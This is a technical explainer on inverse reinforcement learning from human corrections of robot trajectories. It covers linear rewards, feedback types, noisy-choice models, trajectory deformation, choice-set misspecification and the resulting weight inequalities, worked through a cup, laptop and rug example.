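# Learning reward functions from human corrections of trajectories in Markov decision processes

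## Rewards, trajectories and the kinds of human feedback

Learning from corrections is a set of methods in robotics and machine learning for working out what a person wants a machine to do. A robot carries out a task, a person changes a part of the motion they dislike, and the robot uses the change as evidence about the goal it should have been pursuing. Researchers represent that goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Learning from corrections is part of a wider field called inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function from behaviour.

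### Markov decision processes and linear rewards

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (such as where a robot is and what it holds), a set of actions, transition probabilities, a distribution over start states, a discount factor and a reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) experimented on a typical example, a 128 by 128 grid in which an agent tries to step in one of the four compass directions but moves randomly 30% of the time.

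A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from a start state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions up to the end of the episode. A policy covers every state the robot might meet, whereas a trajectory includes only the few it passes through. Most work on corrections uses trajectories, partly because they are faster to compute. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a robot arm has to react while a person is still pushing it. Computing a whole policy takes far too long for that, so the robot plans a single trajectory and replans it after each push.

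The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives t steps into the trajectory is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ below 1 even an endless task has a finite total. If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the total is finite without discounting, so γ = 1 also works.

A handful of pushes is too little data to learn a separate reward for every state and action, so researchers describe states and actions by a short list of features, written φ. In Abbeel and Ng's driving example, one feature indicates whether the car has just hit another car, and another indicates whether it is in the middle lane. A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features, w·φ(s, a), where s is the state, a is the action and w is a vector with one weight per feature. The robot can compute the features itself, but it has to learn w, which determines how much each feature counts and whether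 it raises or lowers the reward.

Linearity has a convenient consequence. Adding up the discounted rewards along a trajectory gives

w·φ(s₀, a₀) + γ w·φ(s₁, a₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂, a₂) + … = w·Φ,

where Φ, the feature sum, is the discounted total of each feature. Take a feature that equals 1 when the robot is over a laptop and 0 otherwise, and a trajectory that crosses laptop cells at steps 0, 1 and 2. With γ = 0.9 the feature sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71; without discounting it is 3. If the weight on that feature is −5, the crossings cost 13.55 in the first case and 15 in the second.

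A linear reward depends on a trajectory only through its feature sums Φ, so two trajectories with equal Φ have equal reward under any weights, however different they look to a person. Similarly, two policies with the same expected Φ have the same expected reward.

### A cup, a laptop and a rug

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a room to a fixed goal. The features are the numbers of steps taken, laptop cells crossed and rug cells crossed, with no discounting. The person's true weights, which the robot does not know, are (−1, −5, −1), so each step lowers the reward by 1, each laptop cell by 5 and each rug cell by 1. Four paths leave from the same start.

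| Path | Steps | Laptop cells | Rug cells | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, the robot's plan | 4 | 3 | 0 | −19 |
| C, the corrected path | 6 | 0 | 1 | −7 |
| D, a longer detour | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| E, a small change to R | 4 | 2 | 1 | −15 |

The reward of R, for example, is (−1 × 4) + (−5 × 3) + (−1 × 0) = −19, the lowest of the four. But a robot with the wrong weights could easily choose it. With weights of (−1, 0, −1), which give no penalty for passing over a laptop, the four paths score −4, −7, −8 and −5, so R scores highest. The person sees the cup heading over the laptop and changes the path to C.

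C is the best path in the table, but a correction does not have to produce the best path. If the person had nudged the robot only as far as E, the true reward would still have risen by 4 points, compared with 12 for C.

### Why learn the reward and not the path

The robot could simply store C and follow it next time, which would already be more than many robots do. Under impedance control, the most common way of handling physical contact, an arm behaves as if a spring held it to its planned path, so it yields to a push and goes back when the person lets go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that carries a mug too high above a table. Someone has to keep pressing it down until the task is over, because the pushing doesn't change the robot's objective.

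Storing the path solves this only for one path in one room, while a reward also applies in places where the person never corrected the robot. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person moves the robot closer to one table. If the robot learns a weight on distance to tables from this, it will pass closer to the next table too. Abbeel and Ng similarly argued that copying an expert's trajectory would not work on a motorway, because the traffic is different every time. They also argued against writing the reward by hand, because although both could drive competently, neither believed he could confidently state how good driving trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians and lane changes.

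There is good evidence that learning from corrections helps within a single task. Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people correct a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. When the robot updated its weights after each push, people used less force and spent less time pushing than under impedance control, and the robot's motion came closer to the one they had been asked to obtain. But the impedance-controlled robot retained nothing from the pushes, so this result alone shows only that some learning is better than none. In later simulations by Losey and colleagues, a robot that learned the objective also outperformed one that bent its path in the direction of the push but left its objective unchanged.

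Carrying a reward over to new tasks is harder. Bajcsy and colleagues left the question open. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, tested their system on 35 household tasks and 16 grocery-checkout tasks and found that it generalised well to new tasks. But Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, argue that a reward learned in one environment often fails in another, because the first environment may offer no paths that distinguish two explanations. For example, if every laptop in a room sits on a rug of exactly its own size, and there are no other rugs, a robot can penalise only rugs and still behave correctly until someone moves a laptop to a bare table.

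A policy can perform nearly as well as the expert's even if the learner never recovers the true reward. Abbeel and Ng proved that if a policy's average feature sums lie within ε of the expert's, its expected reward also lies within ε of the expert's, for any true reward weights of length at most 1. Their algorithm relies on this result and may never find the right weights. But the guarantee holds only in the environment where the feature sums match. The best reason to learn the reward itself is to transfer it to other environments, though a wrong reward also does the most damage there.

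### From demonstrations to pushes

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem of extracting a reward from observed optimal behaviour. They found that a large set of rewards fits the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, every policy is optimal under a reward that is zero everywhere, as Jordan Alexander (2018) notes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. For tasks with too many states to list, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features. Abbeel and Ng (2004) kept that linear form and allowed for an expert who tries to maximise the reward without necessarily succeeding. Both papers used whole demonstrations as data.

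The step towards learning from corrections came from research on web search. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) considers a user who receives the results A, B, C, D and clicks on B and D. The clicks suggest that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C, which improves on the engine's ranking but is probably not the best possible one. Shivaswamy and Joachims called learning from such slight improvements coactive learning. Jain and colleagues applied the idea to robot arms, with users improving a proposed trajectory before the robot's next attempt. Bajcsy and colleagues let users correct the robot during the task, with pushes that changed the rest of its current motion.

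More recent work learns from more than changes to the robot's motion. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people and drew on both the robot's behaviour before each intervention and the change that followed. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) keeps the robot's motion fixed and lets the person change the environment, for example by moving a laptop.

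### Four kinds of feedback

Corrections are one of several ways people give robots evidence about a reward. Four of these ways are relevant here, and they differ in what the person sees, what the person does, and how much the robot must infer.

| Feedback | What the person sees | What the person does | What stays implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The task, with no attempt by the robot to react to | Performs the task, or guides the robot through it, as well as possible | All the other trajectories the person could have given |
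| Pairwise comparison | Two trajectories | Picks the better one | Nothing about the options, since both are in view |
| Correction | The robot's own trajectory, planned or under way | Changes it | The other changes open to the person and, after a push, the full path the person had in mind |
| Emergency stop | The robot's trajectory so far | Halts the robot | The alternative of letting it carry on, and where it would have gone |

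The last column matters because a robot must interpret feedback before it can learn from it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice that roughly maximises reward. To learn from the choice, a robot needs the choice set, which is the options the person is assumed to have chosen from, and a grounding, which is the rule that maps a human act to a trajectory. Both are obvious when a person compares two trajectories. But when a person shoves the elbow of a robot arm, the robot has to construct a trajectory from the shove before it can compare anything.

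A demonstration supports the strongest conclusion. If the person had demonstrated C in the cup example, the robot could conclude that C is at least about as good as every other path, including D. If the person instead changes R to C and the robot treats this only as an improvement, it can conclude that C is better than R, but not how C compares with D. It is also much easier for a person to provide a path that is better than R than one that is about as good as any other. Jain and colleagues point out that demonstrating a motion on an arm with many joints means specifying the configuration of the whole arm at each moment, consistently in space and time, while improving a proposed motion may mean moving one point of it. Wang and Fitzgerald likewise regard a correction as an acceptable recovery from where the robot was, which may differ from what the person would have wanted from the beginning.

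In a comparison, the algorithm usually picks both options, so a person shown R and E can choose E but cannot propose C. In a correction, the robot supplies one trajectory and the person supplies the other, which may be one the robot would not have generated. However, a correction can also change features the person did not mean to change. Ngui and colleagues observe that dragging an arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table edge, lengthen its path and alter its posture, and any of these could be what the person wanted. Changing R to C removes three laptop cells but also adds two steps and a rug cell. Taken at face value, the change is as much evidence that the person likes rugs as that they want to avoid the laptop.

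The boundary between corrections and comparisons is not always sharp. One of the three feedback methods that Jain and colleagues built shows the user a ranked list of trajectories on a touch screen and asks them to pick the first one that is better than the top-ranked one. This counts as improving the robot's plan, although the robot generated every option on the list. The other two methods, moving the arm by hand and dragging a point of the path on a screen, are more clearly corrections.

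An emergency stop is the least detailed kind of feedback. Jeon and colleagues interpret it as a preference for the robot staying where it is for the rest of the episode over continuing as planned. If a person stops the robot partway along R, this is evidence against the rest of R, but it does not show whether C or D would have been the better route. Stops are very common in practice, but *MAVRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several types of feedback together, notes that they have received little attention as a source of learning.

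A robot's inference from feedback depends on the options it assumes the person had. Jeon and colleagues use a small grid world in which a robot must get past a rug to reach a goal. If the robot reads a path round the rug as a demonstration, the alternatives include paths that never reach the goal, so it can infer that reaching the goal is good. If it reads the path as a correction, it cannot infer this, because every path the person could have produced by correcting the robot ends at the goal. In the cup example, likewise, all four paths deliver the cup, so no choice among them can show how much the person cares about getting it.

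## What a correction says is better, and better than what

When a person changes trajectory R to C, the safest inference is that they prefer C to R. A robot can learn much more by also assuming that the person prefers C to other trajectories they might have produced. But if the person could not have produced those trajectories, some of what the robot learns will be false.

### The noisy-choice model

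In the model of Jeon and colleagues, a person picks one option c from a choice set. The grounding ψ turns each option into a trajectory ψ(c), which has a feature sum and hence a reward. If the reward is linear, a person with weights w picks c with probability

P(c | w) = exp(β w·Φ(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β w·Φ(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. An option whose reward is d points higher than another's is exp(βd) times as likely. With β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more and more reliably.

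Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose all we know about a person is that their average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Of the many probability distributions that fit this description, the formula above has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about how the person chooses. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. If a person with the true weights could produce all four paths in the cup example, β = 0.1 would correspond to an average reward of about −10, or 3 points worse than C. With β = 1, the shortfall would be about 0.3. The derivation is a good reason to use the formula when we know nothing else about the person, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

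By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief in w after seeing c is proportional to its earlier belief in w times P(c | w). The numerator of P(c | w) favours weights that give the chosen path a high reward, and the denominator penalises weights that also give the alternatives a high reward. The choice set affects the robot's belief only through the denominator.

As β grows without limit, only the best options keep any noticeable probability. The robot can then drop the probabilities and keep every w for which

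w·Φ(ψ(c)) ≥ w·Φ(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in the choice set.

For a linear reward, each of these inequalities constrains the weights to a half-space. These constraints are simpler to work with than probabilities, but one wrong comparison can permanently rule out the person's true weights, whereas in the noisy model it only makes them less likely.

### From a push to a whole path

A push acts at one moment and one place, but a feature such as the number of laptop cells crossed depends on the whole path. *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017) shows how to calculate the change a push makes to the path around it. The method was meant to let people reshape a robot's motion by hand, not to learn a reward. Losey and colleagues later used this calculation as a grounding for reward learning.

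Write the path as a list of waypoints, the robot's positions at equally spaced times. Let U be a list of the same length that holds the force of the push at the moment it happened and zero everywhere else, and let V = C − R be the unknown change to the path. The change should go along with the push, so the work UᵀV should be large. It should also distort the path as little as possible. The measure of distortion is VᵀAV, where A is a symmetric, positive definite matrix that determines which changes count as large. Putting the two together, the robot minimises

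(1/2μ) VᵀAV − UᵀV.

Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero gives AV/μ = U. Hence V = μA⁻¹U, and

C = R + μA⁻¹U.

This is a minimum because A is positive definite. The larger μ is, the farther a given force moves the path.

The matrix A determines the shape of the change. For example, a unit push on the middle of three waypoints between a fixed start and a fixed goal gives U = (0, 1, 0). Under the Euclidean norm, A is the identity matrix, so with μ = 1, V = (0, 1, 0) and only the middle waypoint moves.

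Under the velocity norm, A has 2 along the diagonal, −1 next to the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. VᵀAV is then the sum of the squared differences between the changes at neighbouring points, with the change at the start and goal counted as zero. The equation AV = U becomes

2v₁ − v₂ = 0,
−v₁ + 2v₂ − v₃ = 1,
−v₂ + 2v₃ = 0.

The first and third lines give v₁ = v₃ = v₂/2, and substituting these into the second line gives v₂ = 1. So V = (0.5, 1, 0.5), and the change tapers off evenly towards the fixed ends. This change has a distortion of 1 under the velocity norm, whereas moving the middle waypoint alone would have a distortion of 2.

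The same push could give the robot weak or strong evidence about the laptop, depending on a matrix that an engineer chose beforehand. R crosses three laptop cells. If the person pushes the middle of that stretch and the robot moves only one waypoint, the new path still crosses two of the cells and looks much more like E than C. If the robot also moves the neighbouring waypoints, the path may avoid the laptop entirely.

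Engineers have made this choice in different ways. Losey and O'Malley penalised jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because a minimum-jerk model describes human reaching movements well. They also assumed the person would keep pushing with the same force over the next stretch of path, and fixed position and velocity at both ends of that stretch so the person would not feel a jolt. Losey and colleagues used the velocity norm in their experiments and treated the push as lasting a single time step.

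### How far the change should spread

Experiments are needed to find out which version is closest to what people have in mind. In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, Zhang and Dragan (2018) studied a slightly different situation, in which a person moves one waypoint to a new position and lets go. The robot looks for the path closest to R, as measured by A, that passes through the new position and keeps the same start and goal. The change from R has the same shape as before, scaled so that the waypoint ends up exactly where the person put it. Moving the middle of three waypoints by one unit shifts the three by (0.5, 1, 0.5), as before, and moving the first by one unit shifts them by (1, 0.67, 0.33).

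Jain and colleagues assumed that a correction changes only the corrected waypoint. Zhang and Dragan accept that this may suit a path with a few widely spaced waypoints. But on a smooth path with many waypoints, changing only one makes the arm jerk out to that point and back, which is probably not what the person wanted.

They first compared the norms in simulated rooms with different numbers of objects. In rooms with few objects, spreading the change widely improved learning. In cluttered rooms it often did worse, because moving the rest of the path took the arm past other objects and changed features that the correction was not about. The velocity norm did somewhat better than the Euclidean norm overall, except in rooms with many objects of many kinds.

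Then 26 Berkeley students taught a robot arm to carry a cup close to the table, over the table and away from a laptop. Each student used both norms and gave up to five corrections with each. The velocity norm led to clearly better paths in one of the two test environments and only marginally better paths in the other. Participants also said its paths were closer to what they had intended. Those who could choose where to correct the arm got better results than those told to correct the point of greatest error, so people seem fairly good at picking a useful place to intervene.

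All the participants had seen the ideal path beforehand and were trying to reproduce it, so Zhang and Dragan could measure how well the robot reconstructed a known intention. People with preferences of their own may correct a robot differently. Zhang and Dragan say the biggest limitation of their method is that they have to commit to one norm in advance, since different tasks may need different norms.

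### Corrections that only make sense together

Even with a good norm, the robot can misread a push if the person needed several pushes to get what they wanted. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. The person can move only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second arm restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation will conclude that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

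Li and colleagues apply the deformation repeatedly. The first push turns R into C₁ = R + μA⁻¹U₁, the second turns C₁ into C₂ = C₁ + μA⁻¹U₂, and so on. The robot treats the whole sequence as one choice. A sequence's score under weights w is the sum of the rewards of its paths C₁, C₂ and so on, with later paths counting more, minus a penalty for the total effort. The robot compares this score with the best score any sequence of the same length could reach under w.

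Intermediate paths matter because people are unlikely to crush the groceries on the way to a good final path. Effort matters because people don't usually make pushes that achieve nothing, so weights under which a push was pointless are probably wrong. Finding the best possible sequence of pushes is slow because the robot has to search over both when and how to push, so it does this before the task begins, for a list of candidate weights.

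Nine people corrected two real robot arms carrying a bag, and the robot had to infer which of three candidate rewards they were teaching. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the sequence of corrections, 53% when it compared only the final path with R, and 31% when it treated each push as independent. Guessing would have been right a third of the time, so the robot learned essentially nothing from pushes it treated as independent. But no single push could produce a good result in this task. In a browser-based study with 15 people, the final path was about as informative as the full sequence when there was only one robot to correct. This is strong evidence for treating corrections as linked when a person cannot fix everything at once, but the benefit may be small for simpler tasks.

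### Four readings of one correction

Even with the right C, the robot still has to decide what C is better than. Researchers have used four interpretations, which differ in how much they assume about the person.

The most cautious reading of a correction is that C is better than R, or w·Φ(C) ≥ w·Φ(R). Jeon and colleagues call this "improvement", and its choice set contains only R and C. Even this reading is sometimes false. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested it on web searches by 16 students, using the students' clicks to reorder the results and independent assessors to judge whether the new order was better. It was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the rest were ties in which the clicks had left the order unchanged. Clicking on a link is very different from pushing a robot arm, so these rates may not hold for physical corrections.

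A second reading adds a minimum size to the improvement. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback strictly α-informative if

w·Φ(C) − w·Φ(R) ≥ α (w·Φ(best) − w·Φ(R)),

where "best" is the best path under the person's own weights and α is above 0 and at most 1. With the true weights in the cup example, the most that anyone can gain over R is 12 points. Changing R to E gains 4 of them, so it satisfies the condition for α up to 4/12. Changing R to C gains all 12, so α can be as high as 1.

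Real people will sometimes miss any such target, so Shivaswamy and Joachims define a weaker version, which they call simply α-informative, that subtracts a slack term from the right-hand side. The slack can be different for each correction and measures how far that correction fell short. In a still weaker version, the condition only has to hold on average over the corrections the person might make.

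The robot doesn't need a value for α, which is used only to prove how quickly an algorithm's regret must fall. If the robot did assume a value, the choice would matter a lot, because the condition is hardly stronger than "C is better than R" when α is close to 0 and means that C is the best path of all when α = 1.

The third reading is that C is the best correction the person could have made, given the effort of pushing. For Jeon and colleagues, the choice set is every displacement the person could have applied to the arm at that moment, with each one grounded as a deformed path. Losey and colleagues add a penalty for effort, so that the probability of C is proportional to

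exp(w·Φ(C) − λ‖C − R‖²),

where λ sets how much the person minds pushing. A person may then choose a decent path that is close to R over a better one that is far away. Suppose that the effort penalty in the cup example is 1 point for E, 4 for C and 9 for D. With the true weights, C then scores −11 in total, ahead of E at −16, D at −17 and R at −19.

This reading is hard to use in full because the denominator requires an integral over every path the person might have intended. Losey and colleagues approximate the integral near R, and then only the difference in reward between C and R depends on w. So although their model has the person choosing among all possible corrections, the robot learns from the same comparison as in the most cautious reading.

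Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, keep more of the third reading by sampling alternatives instead of integrating over them. They generate random smooth variations of the stretch of path the person corrected, then train a neural network to give the corrected stretch a higher reward than both the original and the variations. This assumes that C is about as good as any path close to it, which is reasonable if someone carefully guides the arm along that stretch. The assumption is riskier after a quick shove, since a slight variation of C that just misses the rug might well be better.

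In a study with 15 people, the robot's final paths had lower regret than those of two rival methods on all three tasks, and than those of a third method on one task. But each person had given the robot demonstrations and rankings as well as corrections, so it is hard to say how much the random variations contributed.

In the fourth and strongest reading, C is the best of all possible paths, and the robot treats the correction as a demonstration.

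### What happens when the robot reads too much into C

A second person dislikes rugs more than the first and has weights of (−1, −5, −3). For this person, the four paths are worth −19 (R), −9 (C), −8 (D) and −17 (E). D is the best path, but changing R to C still gains 10 of the 11 points available, so it would be a sensible correction, especially if D takes more pushing or the person hasn't thought of it.

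| Reading of the change from R to C | Does the robot keep the weights (−1, −5, −3)? |
|---|---|
| C is better than R | Yes, since −9 is above −19 |
| C gains at least a fraction α of the possible improvement | Yes, if α is at most 10/11 |
| C is the best correction after subtracting effort | Yes, with the effort penalties above: C scores −13 and D −17 |
| C is the best path of all | No, since D is better |

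Under the last reading, the robot excludes this person's true weights. C has two fewer steps than D but one more rug cell, so C is at least as good as D only if crossing a rug cell is no worse than taking two extra steps. For this person, it is as bad as taking three. The robot will therefore keep crossing rugs to save two steps. If the person notices and changes C to D, the robot's two constraints together imply that a rug cell is exactly as bad as two steps. This still excludes the true weights, and no later correction can restore them.

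Probabilities make the mistake less abrupt. The table gives each person's probability of choosing C, first when R is the only alternative and then when the robot assumes all four paths were available.

| β | Assumed choice set | True weights (−1, −5, −1) | Second person (−1, −5, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | R and C | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | All four paths | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 1 | R and C | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
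| 1 | All four paths | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The drop from 0.77 to 0.38 is harmless in itself, because any option becomes less likely when there are more alternatives. The robot learns by comparing the last two columns. With β = 0.1, their values are close whichever choice set the robot assumes, so one correction hardly helps it tell the two people apart. With β = 1 and all four paths, C is 2.7 times as likely to have come from the first person as from the second.

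Suppose the second person changes R to C ten times, because D is too much effort. A robot that starts with equal odds on the two sets of weights, and assumes that all four paths were available with β = 1, will favour the wrong set by about 22,000 to 1. A robot that compares C only with R will still give the two sets almost equal odds. It has learned that both people want to avoid the laptop, but not how much either of them minds the rug, because these corrections can't show that.

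### When the robot has the wrong options in mind

The second person's case is an example of choice-set misspecification, in which the robot is wrong about the options the person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) compared different kinds of this error. They used four 20 by 20 grids containing patches of lava and a goal, and a simulated person who always gave the best demonstration in their own choice set. The robot interpreted each demonstration with the noisy-choice formula but assumed a different choice set. They randomly generated 24 pairs of choice sets for each kind of error.

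Regret was measured against a robot that knew the person's real options, not one that knew the true reward, so negative regret means that the robot that was mistaken about those options happened to do better.

| The robot's assumed choice set | Could the person produce the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person did not have | Yes | −0.04 |
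| Leaves out some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person did not have | No | 0.228 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

In each row the median regret was zero, so in most cases the error made little difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the highest being 24.7. Such cases can occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In one example, the person had only bad paths to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. Every other path in the robot's set was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long paths and lava.

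The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the person's set with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the person would choose the same option from either set. The regret therefore averages to zero over both kinds of error if each pair of sets is equally likely to occur either way round.

The random sets are not very realistic, so a fifth grid used a bias that real people might have. The person considered only paths that end at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had also considered a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. This small mistake led to a regret of 0.666.

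Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should lean towards assuming a large choice set, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, someone uses a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry coffee but cannot avoid spilling most of the cup. If the robot assumes that they could have kept the cup level, it will conclude that they wanted to spill the coffee.

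The argument is about the worst case. Suppose the person always makes the best choice available, and the robot knows this. If the robot assumes the person had more options than they did, one of the extra options may be better than anything the person could do, and the robot will reject the true reward and become certain of a wrong one. If it assumes too few options, the person's choice is still the best of those left, so the robot never rejects the true reward. At worst, the robot's set contains only the choice itself, and the robot learns nothing.

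The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. In the experiments of Freedman and colleagues, adding options was harmless on average if the person could produce the best path, but harmful otherwise. Leaving options out was nearly harmless as long as the robot did not also add false ones. The one real disagreement is about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that assuming too few options makes a robot less certain than it should be, but in Freedman and colleagues' simulations it tended to make robots more certain. The results probably differ because the proof covers only perfectly rational choices, while the simulated robots allowed for noise.

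The case for caution seems stronger for corrections. People often correct a robot because they can improve its path but can't produce the best one, and that is when extra options did damage. However, both papers studied demonstrations, and the experiments of Freedman and colleagues used only simulated people. Neither paper tested how badly a robot goes wrong when it misjudges which corrections a real person can make.

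The robot also can't wait to find out what the person is able to do, because people who are trying to teach rarely show their worse options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person can either tilt a mug or turn it over, and has a β of 5 on rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing the mug turned over even once in 50 demonstrations. With a correction, the robot knows one alternative for certain, because the person could always have left R alone.

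## The inequalities that follow for a linear reward

On the most cautious reading of a correction, C is at least as good as R, so w·Φ(C) ≥ w·Φ(R). Moving everything to one side gives

w·(Φ(C) − Φ(R)) ≥ 0.

The vector in brackets is the feature difference, ΔΦ. The robot can work it out from the two paths alone, without knowing anything about the weights. In the cup example, Φ(C) = (6, 0, 1) and Φ(R) = (4, 3, 0), so

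ΔΦ = (2, −3, 1).

With the true weights (−1, −5, −1), w·ΔΦ = −2 + 15 − 1 = 12, which is the number of points the correction gained.

This is a half-space constraint, so half of all weight vectors satisfy it, including some that are very odd explanations of what the person did. The weights (1, 0, 0) satisfy it, as if the person liked long paths, and (0, 0, 1) satisfy it because C crosses a rug. The correction only rules out weights under which two extra steps and a rug cell are worse than three laptop cells.

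Weights on the boundary make the two paths tie. With (−1, −1, −1), for example, R and C both score −7, so a robot with these weights could propose R again straight after the correction. In *Learning User Preferences from Corrections on State Lattices*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith study a system where a user redraws part of a mobile robot's route on a map. They minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which reverses the signs, and they prevent ties by requiring the corrected route to be better by at least a small ε. No remaining weights can then make the rejected route optimal, so the robot never proposes it twice. Since each task has a finite number of routes, the robot must eventually propose an optimal one. The proof assumes that every correction is a real improvement.

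### Only what follows the intervention matters

Suppose the person intervenes at step k. Until then R and C consist of the same states and actions, so the first k terms of their feature sums are identical and cancel:

ΔΦ = Σ γᵗ φ(C at step t) − Σ γᵗ φ(R at step t), with both sums starting at t = k.

If the robot had first carried the cup three steps down a corridor, R would have 7 steps and C would have 9, and the difference would still be 2. If the corridor had a rug, both paths would gain the same number of rug cells, so the inequality would not change and would give no information about whether the person minded that rug.

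With discounting, every remaining term contains a factor of γᵏ. Dividing by it leaves the half-space unchanged, so a late correction rules out the same weights as an early one. The factor does matter in the noisy-choice model, because the person's choice depends on β w·ΔΦ. With γ = 0.9, a correction at step 10 has the same effect as one at step 0 from a person whose β is 0.35 times as large. There is no obvious reason for people to become more careless as an episode goes on, so it seems better to start discounting from the intervention.

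The shared part may also end before the waypoint the person edited. This happens when the robot spreads the change in both directions along the planned path, as in the experiments of Zhang and Dragan. Cancellation also requires the reward to be a sum over steps. A feature such as the greatest height reached depends on the whole path, so the robot has to compute it for all of R and all of C.

A shared ending cancels less reliably than a shared beginning. If R and C meet again and continue identically, their endings cancel when there is no discounting. But if γ = 0.9 and C reaches the meeting point two steps later than R, everything after that point counts only 0.81 times as much in C as in R.

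### A demonstration gives one inequality per alternative

If the person had demonstrated C instead of correcting R, the four paths of the example would give three inequalities.

| C compared with | ΔΦ | w·ΔΦ for (−1, −5, −1) | w·ΔΦ for (−1, −5, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | (2, −3, 1) | 12 | 10 |
| D | (−2, 0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| E | (2, −2, 0) | 8 | 8 |

The correction gives only the inequality in the first row, which both people's weights satisfy. The comparison with E adds the constraint that a laptop cell is at least as bad as a step. Only the comparison with D excludes the second person's weights.

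Three alternatives are manageable, but a robot with four possible moves at each of ten steps has over a million sequences to compare. But if the robot knows the person's whole policy, it only needs to consider changing one action at a time.

### From trajectories to policies

Ng and Russell derived the condition for this case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let r be the column of rewards, one per state. Let T_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy π, and T_a the matrix for always taking action a. The value V of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

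V = r + γT_πV, so V = (I − γT_π)⁻¹ r.

The policy is optimal if no single change of action, followed by a return to π, would improve any state's value. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gets from here to the result in a few lines. The condition is r + γT_πV ≥ r + γT_aV in every state. The reward of the current state cancels, because the robot collects it whatever it does next, and so does γ. Substituting for V gives

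(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

Each row of this is one inequality on the rewards, and if the rewards are linear in features, it is also linear in w.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the same condition in terms of features. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted feature sum from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. They define the behavioural equivalence class of π as the set of all weights under which π is optimal. It contains every w for which

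w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every optimal action a in that state and every alternative b. This has the same form as the inequality for a correction, with expected feature sums in place of the feature sums of two particular paths.

Their example is a grid of two rows and three columns. The top left cell ends the episode, the top middle cell is grey and the others are white. A white cell has weight w₀, a grey one w₁, and γ = 0.9. The policy starts from the top right cell and goes down and around the grey cell, which takes four moves, although the direct route takes two. For this to be optimal,

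w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀.

Subtracting the shared terms and dividing by γ leaves (1 + γ² + γ³)w₀ ≥ w₁, or 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. The policy also requires w₀ ≤ 0, because if white cells had a positive reward, the agent would stay on them and never finish. The policy chooses one action over three alternatives in each of five cells, which gives 15 inequalities, but these two imply all the others.

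If a person changed the direct route into the detour, the robot would learn only that 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. The weights w₀ = 1 and w₁ = 0 satisfy this, so the robot might wander around the white cells for ever. Demonstrations can also leave the reward uncertain. In the same grid, Brown and Niekum show a demonstration that leaves open whether the two colours are equally bad, while one starting in the top right cell yields the whole equivalence class.

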